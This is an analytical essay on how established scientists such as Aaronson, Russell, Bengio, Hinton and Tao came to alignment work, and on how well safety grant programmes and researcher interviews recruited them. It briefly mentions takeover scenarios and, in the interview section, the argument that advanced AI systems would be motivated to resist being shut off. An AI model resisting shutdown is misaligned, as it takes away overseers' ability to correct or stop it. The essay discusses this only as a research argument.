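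The progress of AI itself is a stronger rival explanation. GPT-3 had been available since 2020 without leading Aaronson to work on alignment, but OpenAI showed DALL-E 2 in April 2022, quite possibly while he was making up his mind. In May 2024 a reader asked whether his time at the company had changed how important he thought AI safety was. Aaronson wasn't sure that it had, after the "one monster update" that GPT's success had forced on him. It seems that AI's progress changed his beliefs, and that Leike's offer then led him to act on them. He might well have turned Leike down if he hadn't seen that progress, but without the offer he might have gone on doing quantum research and writing blog posts about AI.

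It is harder to say how long that would have lasted. In an update to his announcement, Aaronson admitted that he had kept his distance from the subject until he could point to systems like GPT-3 to justify it to critics. He thought the best time to join a fringe topic was when one could see how it might become mainstream, and said he had done this with quantum computing as a teenager in the 1990s. ChatGPT came out five months later and made the subject far more respectable, which by his own standard made the case for joining much stronger.

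Somebody else would probably have asked Aaronson if OpenAI had not. In June 2022 a LessWrong user called P. started a discussion about recruiting famous mathematicians. An anonymous commenter with a background in mathematics had seen Aaronson's February comments and suggested that the community's funders make him a formal offer, followed by a conversation with someone like Christiano. After the OpenAI announcement, the commenter wrote that others had evidently noticed the comments too. The suggestion had no funding and might have come to nothing, but it shows that at least two people independently read the same blog comments and concluded that Aaronson could be recruited.

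The best guess is that OpenAI brought his move forward by a year or two. The main reason to doubt this is his remark that he has never managed to work on things just because he should. If nobody had offered him a suitable puzzle, he could have gone much longer sympathizing with alignment research without doing any.

Even if OpenAI only sped up his move into alignment, it also influenced what he worked on. The announcement listed three possible projects: a theory of learning in settings where a wrong query might kill you, what counts as an "explanation" of a neural network's output, and whether weaker agents can check stronger ones. It didn't mention the watermark, his best-known contribution to AI safety. He developed that because he wanted to make something OpenAI could deploy, so he might well have done different research for another recruiter.

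Aaronson had planned to return to full-time teaching and quantum research after one year at OpenAI, but he stayed for two. In May 2024, shortly before his leave ended, he wrote that he expected to turn some of his academic work towards AI safety, recruit students for it and apply for grants. He now has a three-year grant for his group in Texas from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In late 2025 he was advertising for doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows to start in autumn 2026.

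Aaronson stated his plan while he was still talking about applying for money, so the claim that the grant brought him into alignment fails a hoop test. The grant may well have brought in other people, such as students in his group who might otherwise have worked on quantum computing. OpenAI deserves more of the credit for his staying in alignment. It paid for one year of his time and seems to have redirected part of his research for much longer, although the growing importance of AI would have pulled him in the same direction.

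The move was also a loss to his old field. Aaronson told a prospective student that he wouldn't be teaching quantum information in the coming year, and that concern for the students who had been counting on the course made him hesitate more than anything else.

Aaronson's judgement of his own history has changed. In 2022 he defended his long wait before working on alignment as principled, while admitting that he might be flattering himself. By May 2024 he thought that avoiding the subject for 15 years had been "a huge mistake". In late 2025 he judged that his work had produced useful examples of what theory can do for alignment, but still no systematic answer. Someone who interviewed him only in 2024 would have heard about the mistake but might have missed why waiting had once seemed right to him.

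### Boaz Barak

Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, took part in the same discussion of AlphaCode. Borrowing Aaronson's comparison with a talking dog, he suggested that the system wrote in eloquent paragraphs but wasn't much better than current dogs at reasoning over long time scales. He expected progress to continue and to greatly affect society, but he didn't mention alignment.

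In November 2022, he and Benjamin Edelman developed the point about time scales in an essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They argued that extra intelligence helps most with tasks that have short horizons and clear feedback, and much less with long-term planning, because too much of the world is unpredictable. They concluded that a system pursuing its own long-term goals would have trouble outmanoeuvring people who used AI tools for short-term tasks. This directly challenged the stories of AI takeover that had motivated much of the field.

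In 2024 Barak joined OpenAI while on leave from Harvard and worked on safety there. His later writing still expressed doubts about the takeover stories. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, published in January 2025, he argued that the safety problem would not solve itself, but also that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. His case shows that a senior researcher can do safety work without believing in the most alarming scenarios.

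Barak's predisposition came more from his skills and contacts. He had studied the theory of deep learning for several years, and in 2019 he co-wrote a paper with Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI on why larger models sometimes do worse before they do better. Aaronson says Sutskever was one of the two people who recruited him to OpenAI. Barak therefore already had a link to the company's leadership, and moving into alignment was a smaller change of field for him than for a pure complexity theorist.

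Aaronson may also have influenced Barak. The two are old friends, and before Barak went to OpenAI, he worked on watermarking and they published a joint essay on possible futures for AI in April 2023. These facts make the influence plausible, but they would be unsurprising even if Aaronson's example had made no difference, since two theorists with similar interests would probably have talked about AI in 2023 anyway. Better evidence would be a message from the time in which Barak gave Aaronson's experience as a reason for accepting, or a dated account of who made the offer and how he replied. Barak doesn't seem to have published either.

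Without OpenAI, Barak would very likely have kept working on AI, but it is less clear how much of that work would have been about safety. By autumn 2025 he was teaching a Harvard course on AI safety while still working at the company. The job may have given him the subject of the course, or a professor with his interests might have been teaching it by then anyway.

### Stuart Russell

Russell's interest in the consequences of AI goes back much further. The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, ends with the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. Later editions contained blunter warnings that human-level AI could threaten people's freedom and even their survival. In the late 1990s, Russell also began studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers what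 goals would explain it. This later became a basis for his approach to alignment, in which a machine is uncertain about what people want and learns it from them.

Russell made alignment a priority almost two decades after the question appeared in the textbook, so the textbook doesn't show that he was always going to work on it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he dates the change to 2013, when he became convinced that the issue might be the most important one facing humanity. In 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article warning against complacency about superintelligent machines. In January 2015 he was a leading signatory of an open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial.

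All of this came before Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant for his Berkeley centre, so the claim that the grant converted Russell clearly fails a hoop test. The funder never made that claim. It said that he wouldn't plan to announce such a centre without substantial new money, which passes the timing test because the centre opened after the grant. A smoking gun for the funder's claim might be a letter from before the grant in which he told colleagues that the plan would not go ahead without the money.

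It is easier to judge what would have happened without the grant for Russell than for the centre. He would almost certainly have continued to speak and write about the problem, since he was already doing so without the grant. He would probably also have written some of the same technical papers with his existing students. Most of the grant's effect is likely to be on the careers of the students and staff whom the centre attracted, which a case history of Russell can't measure.

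The gap between 1995 and 2013 is also a reason to be careful with evidence of predisposition. Many AI researchers must have read that closing section and agreed that the question was interesting. If one of them later moves into alignment, a biographer will treat the textbook on his shelf as an early sign, without checking whether researchers who never moved owned it too.

### Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

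Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Bengio and Hinton began to warn publicly about catastrophic risks from AI in the spring of 2023, but LeCun did not. Because the three had similar careers, comparing them is a useful check on explanations that sound convincing when applied to only one of them.

Bengio had plenty of earlier contact with the subject. He signed the 2015 open letter, and he argued about AI risk with students, including David Krueger, years before he changed direction. In October 2019 he joined a Facebook debate between Russell and LeCun over whether advanced machines would resist being switched off, and asked LeCun how he would answer one of Russell's points. A biographer could easily arrange these dated signs of interest into a steady path towards 2023.

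But LeCun and Hinton had signed the 2015 letter too, and LeCun had taken the other side in the 2019 debate, so he had heard Russell's arguments. Later he also saw ChatGPT. If the arguments and the new systems together were enough to change a leading researcher's mind, they should have changed his, so some other difference must have mattered. It may have been Bengio's students, his temperament, or his employer, since he worked at a university and LeCun at Meta. Three cases are too few to tell which, because there are far more possible differences than cases.

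Bengio explains his shift mainly by the speed of AI progress. He told the BBC in May 2023 that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. This fits his account of how ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. It also fits the timing of his first dramatic public step, which came days after GPT-4's release, when he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. His students' arguments seem not to have been enough by themselves, since he did not change course while he was debating them.

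The students may still have made a difference that these tests would miss. Someone who has spent years hearing a case he finds intellectually respectable may need less evidence to act on it. The best evidence for this would be a note from early 2023 in which Bengio recalled a particular argument with Krueger that now made sense to him. The record makes it fairly clear that no funder or company recruited him. He would have entered the field in 2023 without any of the money he has since raised, though his non-profit, LawZero, could hardly have started on the same scale.

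By 2015, Hinton already expected people to misuse AI, but this had not stopped him from building it. The New Yorker reported that November that he had told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He also thought that human-level AI was many decades away.

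In May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. He told the paper he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He wrote the same day that he had left so he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google. As with Bengio, his explanation is that his estimate of the timing changed, and it involves no recruiter.

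Hinton's status as a senior recruit is debatable. He was 75 when he told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering lots of details. He has worked mainly through interviews, lectures and public statements, and his 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics gave him a larger audience. Counting his alignment papers or new doctoral students would therefore miss nearly all of this work. If the aim is public attention, he may well be the most influential person in this group, but no programme can take credit for his influence.

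Some of that attention would have come anyway. Journalists were already writing about the dangers of AI after ChatGPT, and Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter before Hinton spoke. But a pioneer's resignation from Google was a much better story than another signature. Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself about his life's work with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. That is probably truer of his research on neural networks, where he had many able rivals, than of his warnings, because very few people could have attracted so much attention by giving them.

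### Terence Tao

When people in alignment discuss recruiting a genius, they most often name Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said on *DeepMind: The Podcast* that as AI approached human level, it might be best to pause and prove things mathematically about the systems. He wanted the world's greatest minds to work on the problem at that point, and compared the idea to assembling the Avengers. He added that he had talked to Tao about the problem and told him it was more pressing than the great open problems of mathematics.

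This is the best public evidence that anyone approached Tao, and it falls well short of a job offer. Hassabis was describing something Tao might do if a pause happened. P. also quotes him as saying that he hadn't quite told Tao the full plan. Leike, by contrast, had read Aaronson's conditions and could offer him a year's work that met them.

Yudkowsky had written that his institute would "absolutely pay" Tao if he showed up wanting to work on alignment, but his advisers kept telling him that nobody can pay people of Tao's ability to work on problems that don't interest them. He said his side had already verified extensively that paying didn't particularly work for university professors. That may be true, and it would be valuable to know, but his remark includes no names, dates or sums, so nobody else can tell whether the professors turned down a year's salary and an interesting problem or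 only a request to read some essays.

In June 2022 P. decided to write to Tao and posted a draft for comment, giving readers until 23 June to object. In the draft, P. wrote that two leaders of AI research organisations wanted Tao, that the problem was urgent, and that it would affect Tao's family. P. also suggested that Tao start with an introductory course.

A user called TekhneMakre found the draft email to Tao pushy and thought it gave him no reason to trust P.'s judgement about what was important. TekhneMakre thought technical arguments would work better than the names of important people on someone who spends his time on serious investigation. Adam Zerner worried that each clumsy approach would use up some of Tao's patience, and perhaps that of other eminent scientists who heard about it. He suggested going through people Tao already listened to, or paying Tao $50,000 to discuss the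 subject. The anonymous mathematician who had noticed Aaronson's comments pointed out that Tao's blog already attracted cranks who told him how to spend his time. The mathematician thought Tao would probably put a stranger's email in the same category, so it would be better for another professor to write.

The mathematician also disputed the claim about money. Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, had left MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. These examples show that eminent mathematicians sometimes leave for industry, but not that pay was the reason, as the commenter conceded, or that they would have accepted work that bored them. Aaronson's February comments suggest a middle position, in which the salary made a year's leave possible for his family but only an interesting problem could make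 him want it.

P. later added in a note to the post that someone with a much better chance of success would soon try to contact Tao, and that the priority was now to find similarly talented people and to convince Hassabis. The post already included a draft email to Hassabis questioning whether he should wait before assembling his team.

The public story more or less stops there. It isn't clear whether the better-placed person ever wrote to Tao, or what he said if they did. Nobody seems to have published an offer that included a salary, a team and a research question, so there is no known offer that Tao refused. His case therefore doesn't support either Yudkowsky's view that such people are out of reach or the opposite view.

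Tao's later activities show that he was willing to spend time on AI when the request came through a channel he was already part of. He joined the US President's council of science advisers in 2021 and co-chaired its working group on generative AI in 2023. The anonymous commenter had argued that scientists like Tao might respond if the government asked them to think about the problem. Tao has also become a prominent user of AI in mathematics. None of this is alignment research, but it makes a lack of interest in AI a less likely reason for his staying in mathematics. He may never have received a proposal as specific as the one Aaronson received.

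## Grant programmes that funded established researchers

Yudkowsky claimed that his side had "extensively verified" that it doesn't particularly work to pay university professors to work on problems that don't interest them. He didn't say how many professors were involved, so nobody else can work out a success rate. If two of twelve had said yes, some people would call that a failure, but a funder might be delighted.

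Grant programmes leave better records because funders announce the recipients before anyone knows how the research will turn out, and people who later lose interest stay on the list. Suppose that 30 academics receive grants and that six of them are prominent in alignment ten years later. Someone who looked only at those six would find that they all had early grants, and might conclude that grants work very well. Starting from the original list avoids this mistake because it includes the 24 recipients who did not become prominent.

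A list of this kind, called a cohort, protects against survivorship bias among the people on it. Other selection effects remain, because the academics chose to apply and a panel chose among them. The list also leaves out professors who never applied, who may be the ones Yudkowsky had in mind.

### The 2015 round

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, ran the first programme of this kind. Elon Musk pledged $10 million after a conference in January 2015, and the institute set aside about $6 million of it for a first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, nearly 300 applicants competed and 37 teams won grants.

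Some of the 37 winners, including Stuart Russell, were very well established. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Manuela Veloso had held the same post, and Francesca Rossi was president of the field's main international conference organisation. But the winners also included doctoral students and small non-profits, so the round as a whole was not a cohort of senior recruits.

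Most of the grants were small. Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford was to receive $1.5 million, and four conference and education projects were to share about $450,000. That left roughly $150,000 for each of the other 32 projects, many of which ran for three years. Open Philanthropy later noted with some surprise that many of these projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student.

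A professor could hardly drop her other research for a grant that small, though the rules let her spend the money on her summer salary or on relief from teaching. Studies of other sciences suggest that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics even slightly. The applicants also proposed their own projects, so they could choose problems that already interested them. We therefore learn little from the round about whether a large salary can get a professor to work on a problem she finds dull. It is better evidence about what happens when a funder offers academics a little money to do safety research of their own choosing.

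The size of the grants may also have affected who stayed in the competition. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contributed funding. Expert reviewers had advised that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and the institute told the finalists so. Several applicants who were considering withdrawing said that applying was hardly worthwhile, given the length of the proposals, the modest funding and the pressure to ask for less. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the two rounds. GiveWell thought the pressure on budgets might partly explain both this and the small number of deep learning projects. If so, the programme lost some of the established researchers that a funder of senior recruits would most want to study.

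### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assesses the projects about a year and a half after they began. It seems to be the only public review of how a whole cohort of academic safety grants turned out, and it sorts many of the projects into groups.

| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
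| Other promising projects | 9 | Possibly worth funding directly, and unlikely to have happened without this round |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some somewhat likely to have happened anyway; unlikely to be worth funding directly |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

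(Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.) If no project appears twice, the table accounts for 29 of the 37. Open Philanthropy said it had low confidence in several of these judgements because it hadn't studied the projects in depth.

The nine promising projects are the most interesting for judging recruitment, because Open Philanthropy thought they were good and depended on the money. Open Philanthropy doesn't say whether the best four would have happened anyway. So, by its own rough judgement, the round was responsible for between nine and 13 projects of the kind it most wanted, or between a quarter and about a third of the total. It doesn't say how many of those were led by established researchers.

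The review also repeats the institute's report that the round led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists 43 publications, apparently the same ones, but they include working papers and technical reports, one of which dates from 2013, two years before the grants. Workshops that grantees only attended would probably have taken place without them.

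Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its own $1,186,000 had achieved. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is about $148,000 per extra project, or $198,000 per extra project that went fairly well. The whole contribution was less than a quarter of the cost of one of Colbourn's proposed fellowships.

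The evidence is encouraging but thin. First-year reports come from the grantees, who have a reason to present their progress favourably. Open Philanthropy also does not give the same figures for the 29 projects above the line, which are needed to judge how well the panel ranked proposals. Its ranking would look good if 28 of those projects had gone well, but of little use if only 20 had.

It is also unclear whether the eight projects depended on Open Philanthropy's money. In August 2015, GiveWell thought it very unlikely that the institute would have funded the extra projects without the contribution, but it thought other funders might well have supported some of them. By 2017, Open Philanthropy found it plausible that the institute would have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants. In that case, part of the contribution increased those other grants.

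Open Philanthropy also influenced the round through Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and now the head of Anthropic, who sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first stage, and ten of them advanced. Four of the ten won grants, at least four failed at the second stage, and the other two either failed or withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought the ten would probably not have advanced without him, so it gave itself much of the credit for the four grants. His work on the panel may therefore have changed half as many grants as the $1,186,000 did.

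The round may also have affected people who received no money. Grantees ran a workshop on reliable machine learning at a leading conference in 2016, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field. Russell argued for including language similar to the institute's in a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). But an NSF official had contacted him partly because of the institute's open letter, which came before the grants, and Open Philanthropy wasn't sure the round had played any part. Open Philanthropy also suspected, without specific evidence, that the round was linked to a US defence programme on explainable AI.

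Open Philanthropy was not an independent judge. Daniel Dewey, who made many of the assessments, had helped the institute run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. But Open Philanthropy admitted much that a funder might prefer to hide. Howie Lempel, its main contact during the round, thought the benefits justified the money but was less sure that they justified his time.

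The review mostly avoids naming projects, to allow frank judgements without harming anyone's reputation. This probably made it more honest, but it also means outsiders can't check the judgements against what the grantees did over the next nine years. If a list of the four best and the two most disappointing projects still exists, it would now be valuable, because it would show how well an informed funder can predict success after 18 months.

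### Relabelled work

Open Philanthropy came away more worried about proposals that claimed to address AI safety but in practice continued research the applicants would have done anyway. We might expect such relabelled work if Yudkowsky is right about professors, since someone who takes money for a problem that doesn't interest her can carry on with her own and change the description. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many of the 37 projects it had in mind.

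In its call for proposals, the institute asked for research on making AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable, and said the money should go to work that would otherwise not happen. Applicants had to explain how the project fitted into their current research and list their other grants, held and pending. An evaluator could use the applications to look for existing work that had been relabelled to fit the call. If a professor already had government money for almost the same project, the new grant probably changed little.

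Relabelling is much harder to recognise from publications. The institute's list includes *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Russell and his colleagues study a machine that must learn what a person wants. It also includes *Closing the gap between short and long xors for model counting*, which sounds like ordinary computer science. That paper may have come from a project led by Stefano Ermon of Stanford, who had proposed methods of probabilistic reasoning with guarantees of accuracy. Model counting is relevant to such methods, and GiveWell named Ermon's project as an example of a research direction it found promising. A reader who judged by the title would miss this connection. But the connection doesn't show that the grant caused the work, since Ermon might have written the same papers with other money.

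Researchers who continue earlier work are not always relabelling it. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon proposed to extend KeYmaera, a program that checks whether systems such as aircraft and cars are safe, to systems that contain AI. He openly said that he had already used it to analyse a system for preventing mid-air collisions. The grant made very little difference if he had planned to do this extension anyway. But if he would otherwise have kept to systems without AI, it changed the direction of his work, even though most of the tool already existed.

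A grant's effect can also be uncertain for projects that were about AI safety from the start. Grace (2015) reports in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her project on the future of AI had $8,700 from another Oxford-linked funder to last until September 2015, and that the institute's $49,310 would pay for another year. The project clearly existed before the institute's grant, and she had no need to relabel it. But the two grants together covered only one part-time researcher and a few extras, so the project might have shrunk or stopped without the second one.

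An evaluator could measure relabelling by asking experts to read papers from before and after the grant, without seeing who funded them. In an invented example, 20 percent of a group of professors' papers mentioned safety before their grants and 60 percent did afterwards, but experts who judged only the problems and methods counted 20 percent as safety research before and 30 percent after. The share of safety research therefore rose by 10 percentage points, and the other 30 points of the apparent change came from new descriptions. The evaluator would still need a comparison group, because the professors might have made the same shift without grants.

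### Who was still working on safety ten years later

Enough time should have passed to show who from the 2015 cohort stayed in AI safety. Nobody seems to have published a full follow-up, but a partial one is possible using the contributor list of the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025. A simple rule is to count academics as still involved in safety if they led one of the 32 research projects in 2015 and appear on that list.

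At least three people pass this test: Russell, Dietterich, and Percy Liang of Stanford. By a rough count, about 20 of the 32 project leaders held university faculty posts in 2015, and these three make up around 15 percent of that group. Of the three, only Russell and Dietterich were clearly senior, because Liang was still an assistant professor.

The rule misses people such as Vincent Conitzer, who led a 2015 project on moral decision-making in AI and later set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon to study cooperation among AI systems. It also favours prominent people, because governments and organisers invite them to advise on reports. Advising on a report needn't involve any new research, and a contributor in January 2025 may have been doing something else by 2026. So 15 percent is probably too low an estimate of the share who still do some work on safety, and could be too high for the share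 who made it their main subject.

A proper follow-up would find what all 32 leaders published in 2025 and 2026 and have someone who didn't know about the grants decide which papers were about safety. It would record who had retired or moved to companies that publish little, so that it didn't count them as having lost interest. One person could probably do it in a few weeks.

Even a complete follow-up would not show what the grants caused. Russell had made the subject a priority before the round existed, and Aaronson had decided to continue with alignment before he received his later grant. The grant's influence is harder to rule out for Dietterich, who gave his AAAI presidential address on robust AI in February 2016, a few months after his grant began. But since he cared enough about the subject to devote the address to it, he may well have cared about it before he applied for money.

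Some of the round's best-known grantees were not yet established researchers. Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he won a grant to study how an AI system could act as a human overseer would have wanted. The same concern motivated his later work on RLHF. Jan Leike, who recruited Aaronson seven years later, is the first author of one of the 43 publications. Both were already committed to the subject, so the grants may deserve little credit for their careers. Still, a funder deciding whether to back professors or students would learn more from comparing the two groups within this cohort than from studying the professors alone.

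### Later programmes

Later funders have offered academics much more money. In 2023 the NSF opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, and ExecutiveGov reported that they were for 11 projects. That is an average of almost $1 million each, more than six times the typical project grant in 2015. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set a second deadline in January 2024, and the agency has since archived it.

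OpenAI set up its Superalignment Fast Grants in late 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to fund research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the programme had $10 million and made grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals. It accepted fewer than 2 percent of applications. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, so the people best placed to follow up the grants had left or moved to other work before most of the research could have finished.

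The AI Safety Fund began at about the same time, with more than $10 million from several AI companies and philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that a later group of projects was chosen from over 100 proposals. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also funds academics who work on AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project announced its first 60 awards only in February 2026.

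| Programme | Money | Known about selection | Public review of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $7 million | 37 of nearly 300 | Yes, after 18 months |
| NSF, from 2023 | $10.9 million for the first 11 projects | Number of applicants not announced with the awards | None found |
| OpenAI, from 2023 | $10 million | Fewer than 2 percent | None found |
| AI Safety Fund, from 2023 | Over $10 million | Chosen from over 100 in a later group | None found |
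| Alignment Project, 2026 | 60 awards | Over 800 applications, 101 shortlisted | Too early |

Neither these later funders nor Schmidt Sciences appear to have published anything like the 2017 review. Researchers with NSF grants met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 to discuss safe AI, and individual grantees have published papers. But a meeting or a list of papers doesn't show which projects disappointed the funder or would have happened without the grant.

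The later programmes would be a better test than the 2015 round. A grant of $1 million can pay for several students and some of a professor's own time, so it could plausibly change what a laboratory works on. If most of these laboratories returned to their old subjects when the money ran out, that would be reasonable evidence for a pessimistic view of paying professors. If most kept working on AI safety, the grants might have worked, or AI safety might only have become a good subject for any computer scientist.

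### Applicants just above and just below the line

The best way to separate these explanations without choosing grantees at random is to compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Suppose a panel scores proposals out of 100 and funds those with 70 or more. An applicant with 71 gets the money and one with 69 doesn't, though the first is probably no better than the second and a different panel might have reversed their scores.

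Selection bias could explain much of the difference in outcomes between all the applicants who won grants and all those who didn't, because a panel gives higher scores to people with better ideas and more interest in the subject. If these qualities change smoothly with score, the bias shrinks towards zero as we compare applicants closer to the funding cutoff. Any sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff is then the effect of winning. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

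Suppose 60 percent of all funded applicants are working on alignment five years later, compared with 20 percent of all rejected applicants. If the figures are 45 percent for applicants just above the funding cutoff and 35 percent for those just below it, a grant added only about ten percentage points for applicants near the cutoff, though the funder might credit her grants with the full 40-point difference. The effect might be larger or smaller for applicants with very high scores, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

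Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this approach in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011). They studied applications made between 1980 and 2000 for the US National Institutes of Health's standard research grant, worth roughly $1.7 million. Winning a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. They attributed the small increase to losing applicants often finding money elsewhere and continuing their research. This fits GiveWell's expectation that other funders would have supported some of the 2015 projects.

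Jacob and Lefgren counted publications, but a funder of alignment research wants to change what the publications are about. A grant could leave a professor's total output the same while moving half of it to alignment, so their result doesn't show that her grants will do almost nothing. It is still a good reason to find out what unsuccessful applicants did next before claiming credit for what the successful ones did.

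In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) studied recent PhDs who applied to a large Dutch grant programme. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the funding cutoff received more than twice as much research funding as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and his colleagues found no evidence that achievements made possible by the first grant helped winners in later competitions. Part of the difference arose because the losers applied for later grants less often.

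In 2015, GiveWell added money to the round partly because it worried that rejection might discourage talented applicants from working on AI safety. If rejection does have that effect, a ten-point gap between the shares of applicants just above and just below the funding line who stayed in the field could mean that grants kept ten people in a hundred, or that rejections drove ten away. In the second case, a funder who invited 800 applications and rejected 740 could do harm. To tell which explanation is right, she would also need to compare the applicants with similar researchers who never applied.

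The 2015 round can't be used to compare proposals just above and just below the funding line. The panel produced a final ranking, but GiveWell said it couldn't share the rejected proposals. Open Philanthropy also moved the line. Its representatives attended the final meeting, concentrated on the proposals their money might affect, and chose a sum large enough to fund everything the panel considered strongest. The line therefore probably fell where the panel saw a drop in quality, and the first proposals below it may have been noticeably worse than the last ones above it.

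The Alignment Project is more promising, because 41 proposals reached the shortlist but were not funded. To allow the comparison, the fund would have to keep the original scores, record the cutoff, and note any proposal that it funded out of order (to balance topics, for example). It would also need to follow winners and losers equally carefully, recording what each had published on alignment before applying, what other money they later received, and what they were working on some years afterwards. Whoever judged the later work should not know who had won, since only winners have a reason to describe their research as alignment.

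The fund could give the data in confidence to an outside researcher who published only the totals, since most unsuccessful applicants wouldn't want their scores made public. Bol and his colleagues had the scores and decisions for every application in their study. A funder could ask for permission to share the data on the application form, before anyone knows who will win.

One round would probably still be too small, because the comparison would need roughly 80 people on each side of the line, about as many as the test of mentoring needed. Several funders could reach that number by pooling their rounds if they agreed in advance on what counts as working on alignment. OpenAI may already have enough applicants in its records, since it rejected at least 49 for every one it accepted.

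## Interviews and outreach calls with established researchers

Grant cohorts include only researchers who were interested enough to apply, so learning about those who never applied requires talking to them. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and the risks of advanced AI. According to *Interviews*, the site that presents the results, 92 came from a random draw of 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five were outside recommendations.

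### The 2022 interviews

Gates emailed most of these researchers without any introduction and paid them for a conversation of 40 to 60 minutes. Nearly all of them heard two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 accepted the first argument, and 55 accepted the second.

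No recruiter had picked the 92 interviewees for their interest in alignment, and the invitation didn't mention AI safety. But they chose to take part, and Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 percent of the people invited from the conferences responded. Gates thought those who did were more likely to be friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help, talk about their work or earn the money. These qualities and motives have little to do with alignment, so the interviewees were probably less predisposed towards it than most recruits.

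Most of the interviewees were also less established than the senior researchers a funder would want to support. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, only five were associate or full professors, and their average age was about 31. The interviews are better evidence about working researchers in general than about people like Russell or Hinton.

The interviews also date from nine months before ChatGPT, when 76 percent of the interviewees had heard of AI safety and 41 percent of AI alignment. Of the 55 who gave some answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Aaronson had set much the same condition on his blog that February. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates how common interest was.

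At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51 percent) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15 percent) reported a new action. If the other four had replied, the share reporting a lasting effect would still have been between 49 and 53 percent.

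None of the 12 researchers who took a new action had expressed interest in alignment research when Gates interviewed them. Gates heard back from 11 of the 13 who had expressed interest, and at the average rate one or two of those 11 would have acted. At that rate, there is about an 18 percent chance that none would act, so we can't conclude that interested people are less likely to act. Still, a recruiter who had kept in touch only with the interested people would have missed all 12. We also don't know how substantial the actions were, since a "new action" could be a new project or a remark to a colleague.

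### What predicted a lasting effect

Recruiters would like to know in advance whom a conversation will affect. Interviewees who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to accept the arguments, but not clearly more likely to report an effect months later. If anything, the interviews may have affected newcomers more.

Accepting the arguments was not a reliable predictor either, as the 82 replies show.

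| View in the interview | Replies | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the argument about designers' intentions | 47 | 45% | 19% |
| Did not accept it | 35 | 60% | 9% |
| Accepted the argument about shutdown | 46 | 54% | 11% |
| Did not accept it | 36 | 47% | 19% |

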